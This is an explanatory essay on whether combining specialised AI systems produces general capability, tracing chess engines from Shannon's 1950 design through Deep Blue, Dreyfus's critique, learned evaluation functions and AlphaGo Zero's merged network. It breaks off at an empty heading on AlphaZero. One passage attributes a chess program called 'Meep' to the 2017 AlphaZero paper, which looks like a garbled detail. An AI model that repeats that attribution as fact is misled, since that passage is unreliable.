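# Does combining specialised AI systems into one model produce general capability? The case of chess engines

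## What the question means and how a chess engine works

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. The best engines play far better than any human, but they can't do anything else, such as translate a letter or plan a journey. Engineers have built similar specialists, meaning programs or models made for one domain, for many other jobs. The question is whether a system that combines several specialists has general capability or only several specialities.

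Chess engines are a useful example because each one already combines several parts, and because people on both sides of the argument have cited them. But "combining" and "general" each have several meanings, and the answer can depend on which meanings are used.

### Search and evaluation

A component is a part with its own job, whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it. Most engines have two main components. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The evaluation function gives a position a number that shows which side is better off, without looking ahead.

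In principle, a search could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards from the results, but this would take far too long. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) did the calculation in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. An engine therefore has to stop searching before the end of the game and estimate how good the position is. Shannon offered a rough formula for this estimate. For each feature in the table below, it subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by a fixed number. The sum of the products is the evaluation.

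| Feature | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

Shannon meant this formula only as an illustration and thought it should include many other terms. If White is a rook ahead, but Black has an extra pawn and ten more legal moves, the formula gives 5 − 1 − 1 = +3, an advantage for White. The king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else.

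The minimax rule connects the two components. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The engine evaluates the four resulting positions, with higher numbers better for White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +9 |
| A | A2 | −3 |
| B | B1 | +1 |
| B | B2 | +2 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest number, so move A is worth −3 and move B is worth +1. White chooses the higher of these and plays B. The +9 represents a queen that White wins only if Black blunders, so it doesn't affect the choice. A deeper search works back from the last positions to the first move in the same way, taking the lowest number at Black's turns and the highest at White's.

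Neither search nor evaluation works well without the other. Shannon pointed out that his evaluation formula means little in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count of the pieces puts White nine points ahead, and searching one move further corrects the mistake.

Plain minimax, however, takes too long to search deeply. The developers of Stockfish, a leading free engine, estimate that even at millions of positions per second it would reach a depth of about eight or ten half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). Engines go deeper by dropping unpromising branches, searching doubtful ones less deeply and following forcing moves further. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 searches an average of about 1.5 moves at each half-move, and it sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

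### Elo ratings

Players and engines alike get their strength measured on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into a prediction about results. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts 0.5. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives an expected score of 0.76. For a lead of 400 points the sum is 1/1.1, or 0.91. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, use this formula for American tournaments. The international federation, FIDE (2023), uses a fixed table instead, and gets 0.76 and 0.92.

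The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. Ratings from different pools can diverge widely. Under Glickman and Doan's conversion rule, a FIDE rating of 1500 becomes about 1277 in the American system, while a FIDE rating of 2500 becomes 2570.

The problem is worse with engines. Stockfish 15.1 was rated above 4000 on some engine lists, but those ratings come from games against other engines, and its developers consider it almost impossible to establish a rating on the human scale. Top engines also draw nearly every game they start from a balanced position. A match of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory, yet its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only about 60 points. Testers can widen such gaps by starting games from positions that favour one side, so the same two engines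 can be further apart on one list than on another.

### Neural networks and language models

The 9, the 5 and the 0.5 in Shannon's formula are weights, which determine how much each feature of the position counts. Shannon picked them by hand. A neural network is a much larger formula with many weights, sometimes billions, and a training process sets their values.

The network takes in numbers, for instance a code for which piece stands on which square. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds the products into several sums, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results go into another layer, which does the same with its own weights, and the last layer gives the output. Training starts from random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired output,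 works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After enough examples, the outputs are usually good, including for inputs the network was not trained on. Nobody has to specify what each weight is for, and often people don't know what a particular weight is for even after training.

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Developers usually train it further on examples of requests and good answers. A chess engine's network may output only a single number for a position, whereas a language model outputs text, which can contain a translation, a computer program or a chess move. This range makes a language model an obvious base to which developers can attach specialised systems.

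### Four forms of integration

The loosest way to join specialists is for one program to call another as a tool. A language model can write out a chess position in notation that an engine accepts, and the engine sends back a move. Neither program changes, so the chess skill stays in the engine, and without access to it the language model plays exactly as it did before. A router is a simple variation that examines each request and passes it to one of several specialists.

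Engineers can also connect the components internally and train the connection. In *LLM Augmented LLMs*, Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024) froze the weights of two language models and trained new layers between them so that the larger model could use the smaller one's intermediate results. The smaller model had memorised numbers for 25,000 short strings of letters. It could replace the strings in an expression with their numbers 98.1% of the time, but it solved only 4.2% of ordinary arithmetic problems. The larger model solved 73.7% of those problems but had not learned the strings. The combined model could do arithmetic on the strings, which neither model could do alone. It could do this across the whole set, although the examples used to train the connection covered only a fifth of the strings.

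Joint training replaces separate components with one network that learns from chess games, translations and everything else, using the same weights for all of it. This requires all the data to be in one place, and Bansal and colleagues note that privacy rules or the boundaries between organisations may prevent that. Adding a domain to a finished model is also risky, because training on new material tends to damage old skills.

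The remaining possibility is to turn finished specialists into one model. Merging does this with the weights themselves. In a method called task arithmetic, engineers start from specialists that all descend from one base model, subtract the base model's weights from each specialist's, and add the differences back to the base:

merged weights = base + λ × (sum of the specialists' differences from the base)

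With k specialists, λ = 1/k gives their plain average and λ = 1 adds every difference in full. The differences may interfere with each other. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) describes a test for this, which adds specialists in every combination at full strength and measures how much of each one's gain remains. The subtraction only makes sense if the weights correspond one to one, so this method can't average a chess network with a language model. Distillation avoids that restriction by training one model to reproduce the outputs of one or more teacher models of any design, including chess engines.

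### Four things people call "general"

Suppose a system consists of a chess engine, a French-to-English translator and a router that picks between them. It is tested on 100 chess positions and 100 French sentences. The engine would get 95 of the positions right and the translator 90 of the sentences. With a perfect router, the system scores 185 out of 200, about twice what either part would score alone. The system gets right only requests that one of its parts would have got right alone, even though its score on this mixed test looks like a big step towards generality.

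Coverage means that the combined system does what its parts could already do and no more. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses the word in nearly the same sense, to mean the questions that at least one model in a group can answer. One model in its group of eight was not the most accurate overall but still added to the group's coverage, because it answered chemistry questions that all the others got wrong.

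Coverage is the upper limit on a router's performance, and real routers stay well below it. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best set-ups scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below what a perfect choice among the same models would have achieved. These routers chose among language models with overlapping abilities. Telling a chess position from a French sentence is much easier, so the engine-and-translator system should come closer to its limit.

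Composition is a stronger result, in which the combined system does a task that needs several parts at once and that none could do alone. A test for the example would be a paragraph of French that describes a chess position in words and asks for the best move. The translator can translate the paragraph into English but cannot find a move. The engine cannot read the paragraph in either language because it needs the position in formal notation. The router must pick one of them, so the system fails either way.

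A programmer could write a chain for this request that translates it, converts the description into notation and calls the engine. The chain would succeed, but the programmer would have supplied the plan, and the next kind of mixed request would need a new one. A fair test therefore uses combinations that the builders did not prepare. Skill-Mix, a test that *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) adopts, requires a model to write a short text that combines several randomly chosen language skills. A list of 100 skills has more than 75 million different sets of five, far too many to train a model on each one.

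Skills that work well separately can fail when combined. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows this with simple digit tasks. One skill shifts a row of digits to the left, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. The experiment stored each skill as a small learned block of input to a frozen language model. When the models had both blocks and had to apply the two skills in a single pass, average accuracy was 7.6% at best. When the first result was written out and used as input to a second pass, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

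Training a skill next to a particular partner helped mostly with that partner. On two of the models, such pairs reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%. When the experimenters replaced the partner with another block that did the same operation well alone, the medians dropped to 12.7% and 0.5%. These are small models doing artificial tasks, and the same skills combined well with operations the models had learned earlier, so the results don't apply to every kind of integration. They do show why a test of composition has to measure the combination itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found a related weakness, that putting examples of the simple skills into the prompt could make performance on the combined task worse.

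Two other cases are easy to misread. First, a merged model sometimes beats the specialists it came from. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model fused from a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist solved a geometry problem in three of four attempts, while the mathematics specialist never solved it. This is more than coverage, but it isn't evidence of composition, because a geometry problem doesn't obviously call for coding skill. Second, composition can occur within a single domain. A chess engine's search and evaluation together produce play that neither could produce alone, but the engine can still only play chess.

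Transfer means that skill gained in one domain improves performance in another. An experimenter could test for it by training two copies of a system, one with chess and one without, and comparing their translations. The router cannot produce transfer because a stronger chess engine does not change its translations.

Some people reserve "general" for the ability to learn a new task quickly, from its rules or a few examples. Chess engines are poor at this, even with variants of chess. The official Stockfish plays only standard chess and the versions with shuffled starting positions, so programmers have had to write modified copies, such as Fairy-Stockfish, to play other variants. Combining the engine with a translation system would not make it any better at learning new tasks.

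A 2018 post on the blog Reflections on Technology, Media & Culture discusses the same distinctions using the example of a smartphone, which already holds many clever single-purpose programs. The post argues that an integrated device would have to activate the right program for the situation, apply several programs to one problem, settle conflicts between them, and learn across them. The router does only the first of these. The four outcomes don't include settling conflicts, which a robot would need to do if it heard "turn right" while its camera showed a dead end.

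The word "general" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a method or a system. A general method is a training procedure that works in many domains and produces a separate specialist in each, as AlphaZero did for chess, shogi and Go. A general system is one trained system that performs in many domains and can take on new ones. An experimenter can tell them apart by keeping one set of weights fixed and changing the task. AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go, even though the procedure that trained it also works for Go.

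## Chess programs assembled from hand-built parts, 1950 to 1997

### Early expectations

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of artificial intelligence research, published *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*. They wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. People need judgement and planning to play chess well, so it was natural to suppose that a machine would too.

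Simon predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes the talk in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

In 1950, Claude Shannon thought a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped that creating one would help solve other problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages, orchestrating a melody and making logical deductions. He argued that these tasks, like chess, deal with things other than numbers, require something like judgement as well as trial and error, and have answers that can be better or worse, not just right or wrong.

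Newell, Shaw and Simon made a claim about what a successful chess machine would contain, whereas Shannon hoped mostly for what people would learn by building one. He left open what success would prove, since if a machine played chess well, people would have to either accept that machines can think or narrow what they mean by "thinking".

### Full-width and selective search

Shannon designed his program as a set of parts. One routine made a move on the board, six listed the moves of each kind of piece, and another combined these into a list of all legal moves. A ninth routine evaluated the position, using a formula like the one described earlier. A master program called the other nine and ran minimax on the results.

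The simplest search follows every legal move to a fixed depth. Shannon called this type A, and programmers now call it full-width search. Looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about a billion positions. At a microsecond per position, which Shannon considered very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes for each move. It would still play badly, because it would stop after three moves even if a king was in check.

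Human players search far less. Shannon cited experiments by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. One master followed 16 lines of play, ranging from one to nine half-moves long, and looked at 44 positions in total.

Shannon therefore preferred a selective search, which he called type B. A function scores each move by how much it deserves attention, with high scores for checks, captures and attacks, and low scores for quiet moves. The program follows only moves that score above a threshold, which rises as the search gets deeper. Shannon saw that a crude filter would throw out moves that give away a piece, which look terrible at first sight but are sometimes the best on the board.

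According to the reference site History of Information, the first complete chess program was Alex Bernstein's, which ran on the IBM 704 in about 1957. It used the selective strategy and could beat an inexperienced player. Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrote a selective program. Dreyfus reports that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960.

Programmers found it very hard to write rules that discarded bad moves without occasionally discarding the one good move. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University gave up on such rules and rewrote their program to consider every legal move, an approach called full-width search. Many of the strongest programs of the following decades did much the same. Faster computers helped make this practical, as did alpha-beta pruning, which skips most positions without any risk of missing a better move.

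### The classical components

**Alpha-beta pruning** gives the same result as minimax but skips positions that can't affect the choice. Newell and Simon, John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno invented it independently, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page. In the small tree from the introduction, A leads to +9 or −3 and B leads to +1 or +2. Suppose the engine looks at B first.

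| Step | Position | Evaluation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | +1 | B is worth at most +1, since Black can choose B1 |
| 2 | B2 | +2 | B is worth exactly +1 |
| 3 | A2 | −3 | A is worth at most −3, so White should play B |
| – | A1 | skipped | No value here could make A better than B |

Once Black has a reply that makes A worse than B, the engine can ignore Black's other reply. In this tree, that saves one evaluation out of four. In a real search, A1 might have millions of positions beneath it, and the engine would skip them all.

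The saving depends on the order in which the engine looks at the moves. If it starts with A, it finds that A is worth −3. The first reply to B then gives +1, which is better than −3, so the engine still has to check the second reply and evaluates all four positions.

If there are b legal moves in each position and the search goes d half-moves deep, minimax evaluates b^d final positions. With the best possible ordering and an even d, alpha-beta evaluates

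2 × b^(d/2) − 1

For the small tree, b and d are both 2, and the formula gives 3. For Shannon's search of three moves by each side, b is 30 and d is 6, so minimax evaluates 729 million positions and alpha-beta, at best, 53,999. Perfect ordering lets an engine search about twice as deep for roughly the same work.

Real engines can't determine the best move order before searching, but they get a good approximation from **iterative deepening**. They search one half-move deep, then start again at two, then at three, and so on. Each search first tries the moves that came out best in the previous one. Repeating the earlier searches adds little computation, because the last search is much larger than all of them combined.

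**Transposition tables** let an engine reuse earlier work when different move orders lead to the same position. For example, White can move a pawn and then a knight, or the knight and then the pawn, and reach the same position if Black's replies are the same. The engine stores each position it has searched, along with the result, the depth of the search and the best move found. When the position comes up again, the engine can reuse the result if the earlier search was deep enough. Otherwise it can try the stored move first, which makes alpha-beta more effective.

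**Quiescence search** is meant to keep a program from stopping its search in the middle of an exchange. Shannon proposed a test for whether a position is unsettled, for example because a piece is under attack from a less valuable one. The program would look at least two moves ahead and then continue until the position settled, up to a limit of about ten moves. Later engines mostly used a simpler method. After the normal search, they searched only captures and a few other forcing moves, then applied the evaluation function when these ran out.

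**Opening books** let a program play its first moves from memory instead of searching for them. Shannon suggested storing a few hundred standard openings and playing from them until the opponent deviated. He didn't consider this cheating, because chess masters do the same.

**Endgame databases** do this at the other end of the game. Shannon had considered a dictionary giving the right move for every possible position, but rejected it because there are roughly 10^43 positions. The dictionary is small enough to make when only a few pieces are left. Two kings and a rook can stand on the board in at most 64 × 64 × 64 ways, which gives 524,288 positions with either side to move, many of them illegal. A computer marks every checkmate, then every position from which the winning side can reach one, then every position in which the losing side cannot avoid those, and continues working backwards in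 this way. The completed table contains the best result from every position, so an engine that uses it plays these endings perfectly. But each extra piece multiplies the size of the table by up to 64.

Alpha-beta, iterative deepening and transposition tables let the engine look further ahead in the same time. Quiescence search makes the evaluations at the end of the search more reliable. Opening books and endgame databases supply knowledge that the engine would otherwise have to find by searching, and might not find.

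### Deep Blue

In 1983 Belle, a Bell Labs machine with custom chess circuits, became the first computer to reach master strength. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Feng-hsiung Hsu writes that one of his original goals for Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was to see what would happen if a machine of this type ran about a thousand times faster. Deep Thought defeated David Levy, a strong player who for twenty years had challenged programmers to beat him. It lost a match decisively to the world champion, Garry Kasparov (*ComputerChess History*).

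Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane built Deep Blue at IBM and described its final version in *Deep Blue* (2002). The machine had 30 processors and 480 chess chips. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the other processors. These searched a little further and passed their positions to the chips, which searched the last few half-moves, ran the quiescence search and evaluated the positions. The machine examined between 100 and 200 million positions per second.

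Shannon's example formula had a handful of terms, while Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised roughly 8,000 patterns and gave each a value. Before a search, software adjusted some of these values to suit the position. King safety, for example, counted for less when many pieces had been captured. The team wrote the patterns themselves and set most of the values by hand, an approach that Stockfish's developers eventually abandoned.

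Grandmasters helped to prepare Deep Blue's opening book of about 4,000 positions. The program also used data from 700,000 games between strong players. It gave a small bonus to moves that good players had often chosen and done well with, though the search could override this bonus. Its endgame databases covered all positions with five pieces or fewer and some with six.

Kasparov won the first match against Deep Blue in 1996 by 4 to 2. IBM then revised the chips, added more of them, and made the evaluation function adjustable between games. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the second match by 3½ to 2½. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player, but later engines soon became clearly stronger than the best humans. Two decades later, Kasparov wrote that a chess app on a smartphone could be stronger than Deep Blue.

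Simon's prediction had therefore come true after 40 years instead of ten. Deep Blue fulfilled it by examining more than 100 million positions a second, while de Groot's master had examined 44 in all. Deep Blue's designers hadn't needed to find out what the core of human intellectual effort is.

### What the combined system could do

Combining these parts made chess programs much stronger. They improved from a level a child could beat in 1960 to beating the world champion in 1997. The parts also depended on each other; alpha-beta, for example, saves little search without good move ordering. The programs therefore gained from combining specialised parts, but only within chess.

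Deep Blue had no ability outside chess, and adding more components of the same type would not have given it any. Every part took a chess position and produced a move, a list of moves or a number describing the position. A larger endgame database would have improved only its endgames. Even a chess variant with one new piece would have required different chips, because the circuits that generated moves had the rules of chess built in.

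The ideas were much less tied to chess. Shannon's master program, for example, contains almost nothing specific to chess. It calls one routine to list the legal moves, another to make a move and another to evaluate the position, then compares the numbers. A programmer who replaced those routines with equivalents for checkers could keep the master program unchanged. Alpha-beta works just as well for checkers, because it needs only two opponents who take turns and a number for each final position. Samuel, one of its inventors, was working on a checkers program that later beat a former Connecticut champion.

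Alpha-beta is a general method only in a weak sense, because a person has to supply the rules and the evaluation function for every new game. It also works better in some games than in others. In a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, McCarthy said that chess programs rely on the limited number of branches they effectively have to follow. Go has far more legal moves in each position, and a useful evaluation function for it is much harder to write, so programs of the same design remained weak at Go.

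### Fruit flies and fruit-fly races

In the 1960s the Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. Ensmenger (2011) explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that fruit flies are cheap, familiar and relatively simple, and that what researchers learn from them also applies to more complicated organisms. Chess was supposed to be useful to AI researchers for the same reasons.

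McCarthy agreed with Kronrod about what chess could be used for, but he thought that competition and commercial interest had spoiled it. He wrote that it was as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit-fly races and spent their time breeding flies to win them (quoted in Battles, *Chess Match (11)*, 2010). In a longer extract (quoted in Boylston Chess Club, *artificial intelligence chess*, 2004), he wrote that chess programs had reached grandmaster level with only some of the mechanisms that human players use, and made up for the rest with huge amounts of computation. If researchers understood the missing mechanisms, he argued, they could write programs that played as well with far less computation.

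In a review of Monty Newborn's book on computer chess, McCarthy gave an example of the research he wanted. One of his students had written a program that discovered combinations leading to checkmate. McCarthy considered this a contribution to recognising complex patterns in general, and in the 1970s he told a manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, so. The manager accepted the point but asked that the student leave DARPA out of the acknowledgements. McCarthy also complained that Newborn ignored researchers who used chess to study intelligence, because their programs weren't meant for tournaments.

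Hsu's account of Deep Blue supports part of this complaint. The project began with a question about speed, and the chips provided most of the machine's computing power. But McCarthy objects to how people used chess, and other researchers remained optimistic about it. Donald Michie, who led early AI research in Britain, called the scientific study of computer chess the most important scientific study under way anywhere, in a 1981 interview reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence at CPW*. He compared it to the fruit-fly experiments of the First World War period, which took many decades to produce practical results in genetic engineering.

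Ten years later, researchers on a panel at a major AI conference made a more modest case for studying chess (*IJCAI 1991 Panel*, 1991). They argued that competitions and ratings measure progress accurately, and that psychologists have studied human players in detail. They also pointed out that people reason about chess in ways they use for many other problems, and that chess programs work quite differently. This is a good argument for studying chess, but it is also a reason to doubt that a program's strength at chess shows much about its builders' progress on those other problems.

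### The first-step fallacy

McCarthy thought chess could lead to general results if people studied it properly. Dreyfus questioned whether success at narrow tasks was progress towards general intelligence.

He was responding to a claim by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had edited a well-known collection of AI papers, *Computers and Thought*. In its opening pages, they described intelligence as a continuum, with existing programs at the low end and humans further up. Since nobody had shown that there was an obstacle in between, they saw no reason why programs shouldn't eventually reach the human level.

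Dreyfus answered that there are four kinds of intelligent activity, and that success with one may not lead to progress on the others.

| Kind of activity | What it involves | Dreyfus's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | Meaning and context don't matter | Memorising nonsense syllables, looking up words one at a time |
| Non-formal | What matters depends on the situation | Understanding ordinary language, guessing riddles |
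| Simple-formal | Exact rules, and a computer can work out enough of the possibilities | Noughts and crosses, checkers, logical proofs |
| Complex-formal | Exact rules, but far too many possibilities to work out | Chess, Go |

His main evidence was that early success in the field had repeatedly led to great optimism and then to a standstill. His clearest example was machine translation. Programmers quickly built mechanical dictionaries, which replaced words one at a time, and many people concluded that good translation was close. American government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on the research over ten years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, explained that researchers had solved many problems, but these were the easy ones, and the few left were very hard. Bar-Hillel used the term "first step fallacy" for the general mistake of assuming that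 a successful first step shows that the last step is within reach.

Dreyfus used the image of a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon. He gets closer with every branch, but he will have to come down and try another way. By the same reasoning, chess programs could improve without bringing anyone closer to a machine that understands English.

Hubert Dreyfus was too pessimistic about chess. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and he argued that judging a position depended on a human tolerance for ambiguity that digital computers lacked. Two years later MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat him in a game. Seymour Papert (1968), also at MIT, attacked his arguments at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. Deep Blue later showed that thousands of explicit patterns and a very large search could do what Dreyfus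 had thought impossible to program. Its success does fit something Dreyfus had noticed, which is that wherever researchers had compared the two, programs that relied on plain calculation did at least as well as programs that imitated human shortcuts.

Dreyfus's mistake about chess doesn't settle the argument about the continuum. If chess and ordinary language are different kinds of activity, as he said, even perfect chess would be no evidence of progress with language. Deep Blue fits this view, since it beat the world champion but couldn't read a sentence. But it doesn't prove him right. Feigenbaum and Feldman could reply that Deep Blue's builders had never tried to make it do anything but play chess, and Dreyfus admitted that he had no proof in advance that the larger project must fail.

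A better reply to Dreyfus is that the methods spread to other problems, even though the programs didn't. For example, the computer scientist Richard Korf's 1985 paper *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* adapted iterative deepening to problems without an opponent. His program repeated its search with an increasing limit on the length of the solution, and used an estimate of the remaining distance to abandon lines that would exceed the limit. It found the shortest solutions to randomly scrambled fifteen-puzzles, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a small square frame. Earlier methods had run out of memory or time on these puzzles.

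Planning and route-finding often involve finding the shortest series of steps from a starting point to a goal, so this counts as some of the wider benefit that Shannon had hoped for, though it is still far from translation or composing music. The part that moved from chess to the puzzle was an idea that Korf understood and rewrote. He had to supply the legal moves of the tiles and the estimate of distance himself, just as chess programmers had supplied the moves of the pieces and the value of a rook.

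## Learning replaces the hand-built parts, 1990s to 2017

Deep Blue's programmers set most of its evaluation values by hand, but a computer can also learn such values from games. Between the 1990s and 2017, researchers left more and more of this work to training, first the numbers in the evaluation function and then the patterns it recognised. By 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had built a chess program and given it almost no chess knowledge except the rules.

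### KnightCap learns its weights

Nobody knows the correct evaluation of most chess positions, so a program needs something else to learn from. Temporal difference learning, which Arthur Samuel introduced in his checkers program, uses the program's own later evaluations. An evaluation at move 30 is usually more reliable than one at move 20 because less of the game remains, and the final result is certain. The program therefore adjusts its weights so that each evaluation would have been closer to later ones.

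Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way, from several hundred thousand games against itself, and became competitive with the best human players. Attempts to repeat this in chess were disappointing. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver thought search was one reason. TD-Gammon at first looked only one move ahead, but it's very hard to judge a chess position without looking further.

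Their solution, TDLeaf, trains the evaluation function on positions that the search reaches instead of the positions on the board. In the small tree from the introduction, White's best move is B and Black's best reply is B1, so the value of White's position, +1, comes from the evaluation of B1. Programmers call that position a leaf. After each game, TDLeaf does the following:

1. For each position in which the program had to move, it finds the leaf that gave the search its value.
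2. It subtracts each leaf's evaluation from the next one's to get a difference, d. The last evaluation is replaced by the result of the game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. It changes the weight of each feature by: learning rate × the feature's value in the leaf × (d₁ + λd₂ + λ²d₃ + …), where d₁ is the change at the next move, d₂ the change at the move after that, and so on. It adds up these changes for all the leaves.

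The number λ is between 0 and 1 and controls how much the later differences count. KnightCap used 0.7. Suppose KnightCap has one doubled pawn in a leaf and doesn't yet have a penalty for doubled pawns. The evaluation falls by 0.2 at the next move and by 0.1 at the move after that, then stays level until the end. The sum in brackets is −0.2 − 0.07 = −0.27, so with a learning rate of 1, the weight for a doubled pawn drops by 0.27. The weights of the other features in the leaf change too, even if those features had nothing to do with the decline, but these accidental changes tend to cancel out over many games.

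In the main experiment, KnightCap started with values for the pieces and a weight of zero for everything else. It played people and other programs on an internet chess server, where its rating was about 1650 before learning. After 308 games in three days, its rating had reached 2150, the level of a human master. A companion paper, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver's *TDLeaf(lambda)*, gives 2100, but the difference is within the uncertainty of the ratings. The learned weights were perhaps 50 to 100 rating points stronger than a set the team had written by hand.

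KnightCap's improvement depended heavily on its starting values and its opponents. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, it gained only about 300 points in more than 1,000 games. A copy that learned from 600 games against itself scored only 11% against the copy that had learned on the server. Baxter and colleagues explained that chess has no dice, so a program playing itself tends to repeat similar games.

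Later work showed that self-play could succeed in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Meep, a program that started from random weights and learned from every position in the search tree instead of only one leaf. After training against itself, Meep beat international masters in 13 of 15 games.

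### Giraffe learns its evaluation

KnightCap's programmers still had to decide what the program should count. A neural network can find patterns for itself, but it takes longer to compute than a simple weighted sum, so the engine can't search as many positions. Baxter and colleagues thought this slowness ruled out neural networks for deep searches.

Early results supported them. Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess fed 175 hand-written features into a neural network. It won only 13% of its games against GnuChess with a search two half-moves deep. It was about a hundred times slower than the best engines of its day, according to Matthew Lai's master's thesis, *Giraffe* (2015).

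Lai's own engine, also called Giraffe, was less than ten times slower than the best engines, thanks to more efficient code and better processors. Its network received maps showing which pieces attacked and defended each square, and learned by self-play with TDLeaf. Giraffe played at the level of an international master on an ordinary PC. It beat many weaker engines, most of which searched about ten times faster, so its better evaluations partly made up for its slower search. But the top engines were still much stronger, and Giraffe relied on a hand-designed alpha-beta search.

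### AlphaGo's two networks become one

In Go, programmers had no good hand-written evaluation function to improve on. DeepMind's AlphaGo instead used two neural networks, a policy network and a value network. The policy network gave each possible move a probability. It first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through self-play. AlphaGo's search used the policy network to choose which moves to examine, and the value network to estimate who would win from the resulting positions. It also played out quick games from those positions to see who won. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016.

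AlphaGo still combined specialised parts, though it had learned most of them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a simpler successor, AlphaGo Zero. It learned only from self-play, took only the positions of the stones as input, and no longer needed the quick games. One network with two outputs replaced the separate policy and value networks. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

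Several things had changed at once, so this result doesn't show how much the merger contributed. To find out, the researchers trained four versions on the same two million self-play games. They used two types of layer, the older AlphaGo's and a newer type called residual layers. For each type, one version had separate policy and value networks and the other combined them. Each version then played with the same search and five seconds per move.

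| Change | Effect on playing strength | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Older layers to residual layers | More than 600 Elo points | Better at predicting both moves and winners |
| Separate networks to one combined network | About another 600 Elo points | Slightly worse at predicting moves, better at predicting winners |

A lead of 600 points means an expected score of about 97%. The slight loss of accuracy in predicting moves matters less than it may seem, because the test used moves by human professionals. In another experiment, a network trained on human games predicted more professional moves than AlphaGo Zero's network (54.3% against 49.0%) but was the weaker player.

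Silver and colleagues give speed as one of two reasons for the gain from combining the networks. Two separate networks must each process the board, whereas the combined network processes it once and uses a small extra section for each output. This lets it examine more positions in five seconds.

The other reason, which they consider more important, is that the two tasks share useful features. For example, whether a group of stones can avoid capture affects both the best move and the likely winner, so in a combined network, training on either task can improve the layers that recognise this. Sharing also makes the network less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data. A value network is especially prone to this because all the positions in a game have the same winner, so it can memorise games instead of learning to judge positions.

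AlphaGo's original value network had this problem. When it learned from human games, its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. For a later combined network, the figures were 0.177 and 0.185. The later network also had better layers and put less weight on predicting the winner, so sharing may explain only part of the improvement. The comparison of the four networks also does not show how much of the 600 points came from speed, because each version had the same amount of time rather than the same number of positions.

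Still, this is unusually clear evidence that merging two components can improve the whole system. The conditions also favoured merging, because both components worked on the same game, took the same board as input and learned from the same data. A Go network and a translation system could share much less. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless treated AlphaGo Zero's simplicity as evidence in a wider dispute about how AI would develop.

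The search remained a separate component, and AlphaGo Zero depended on it. A larger version, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 on DeepMind's scale. Without search, playing the move its network gave the highest probability, it had a rating of 3,055.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

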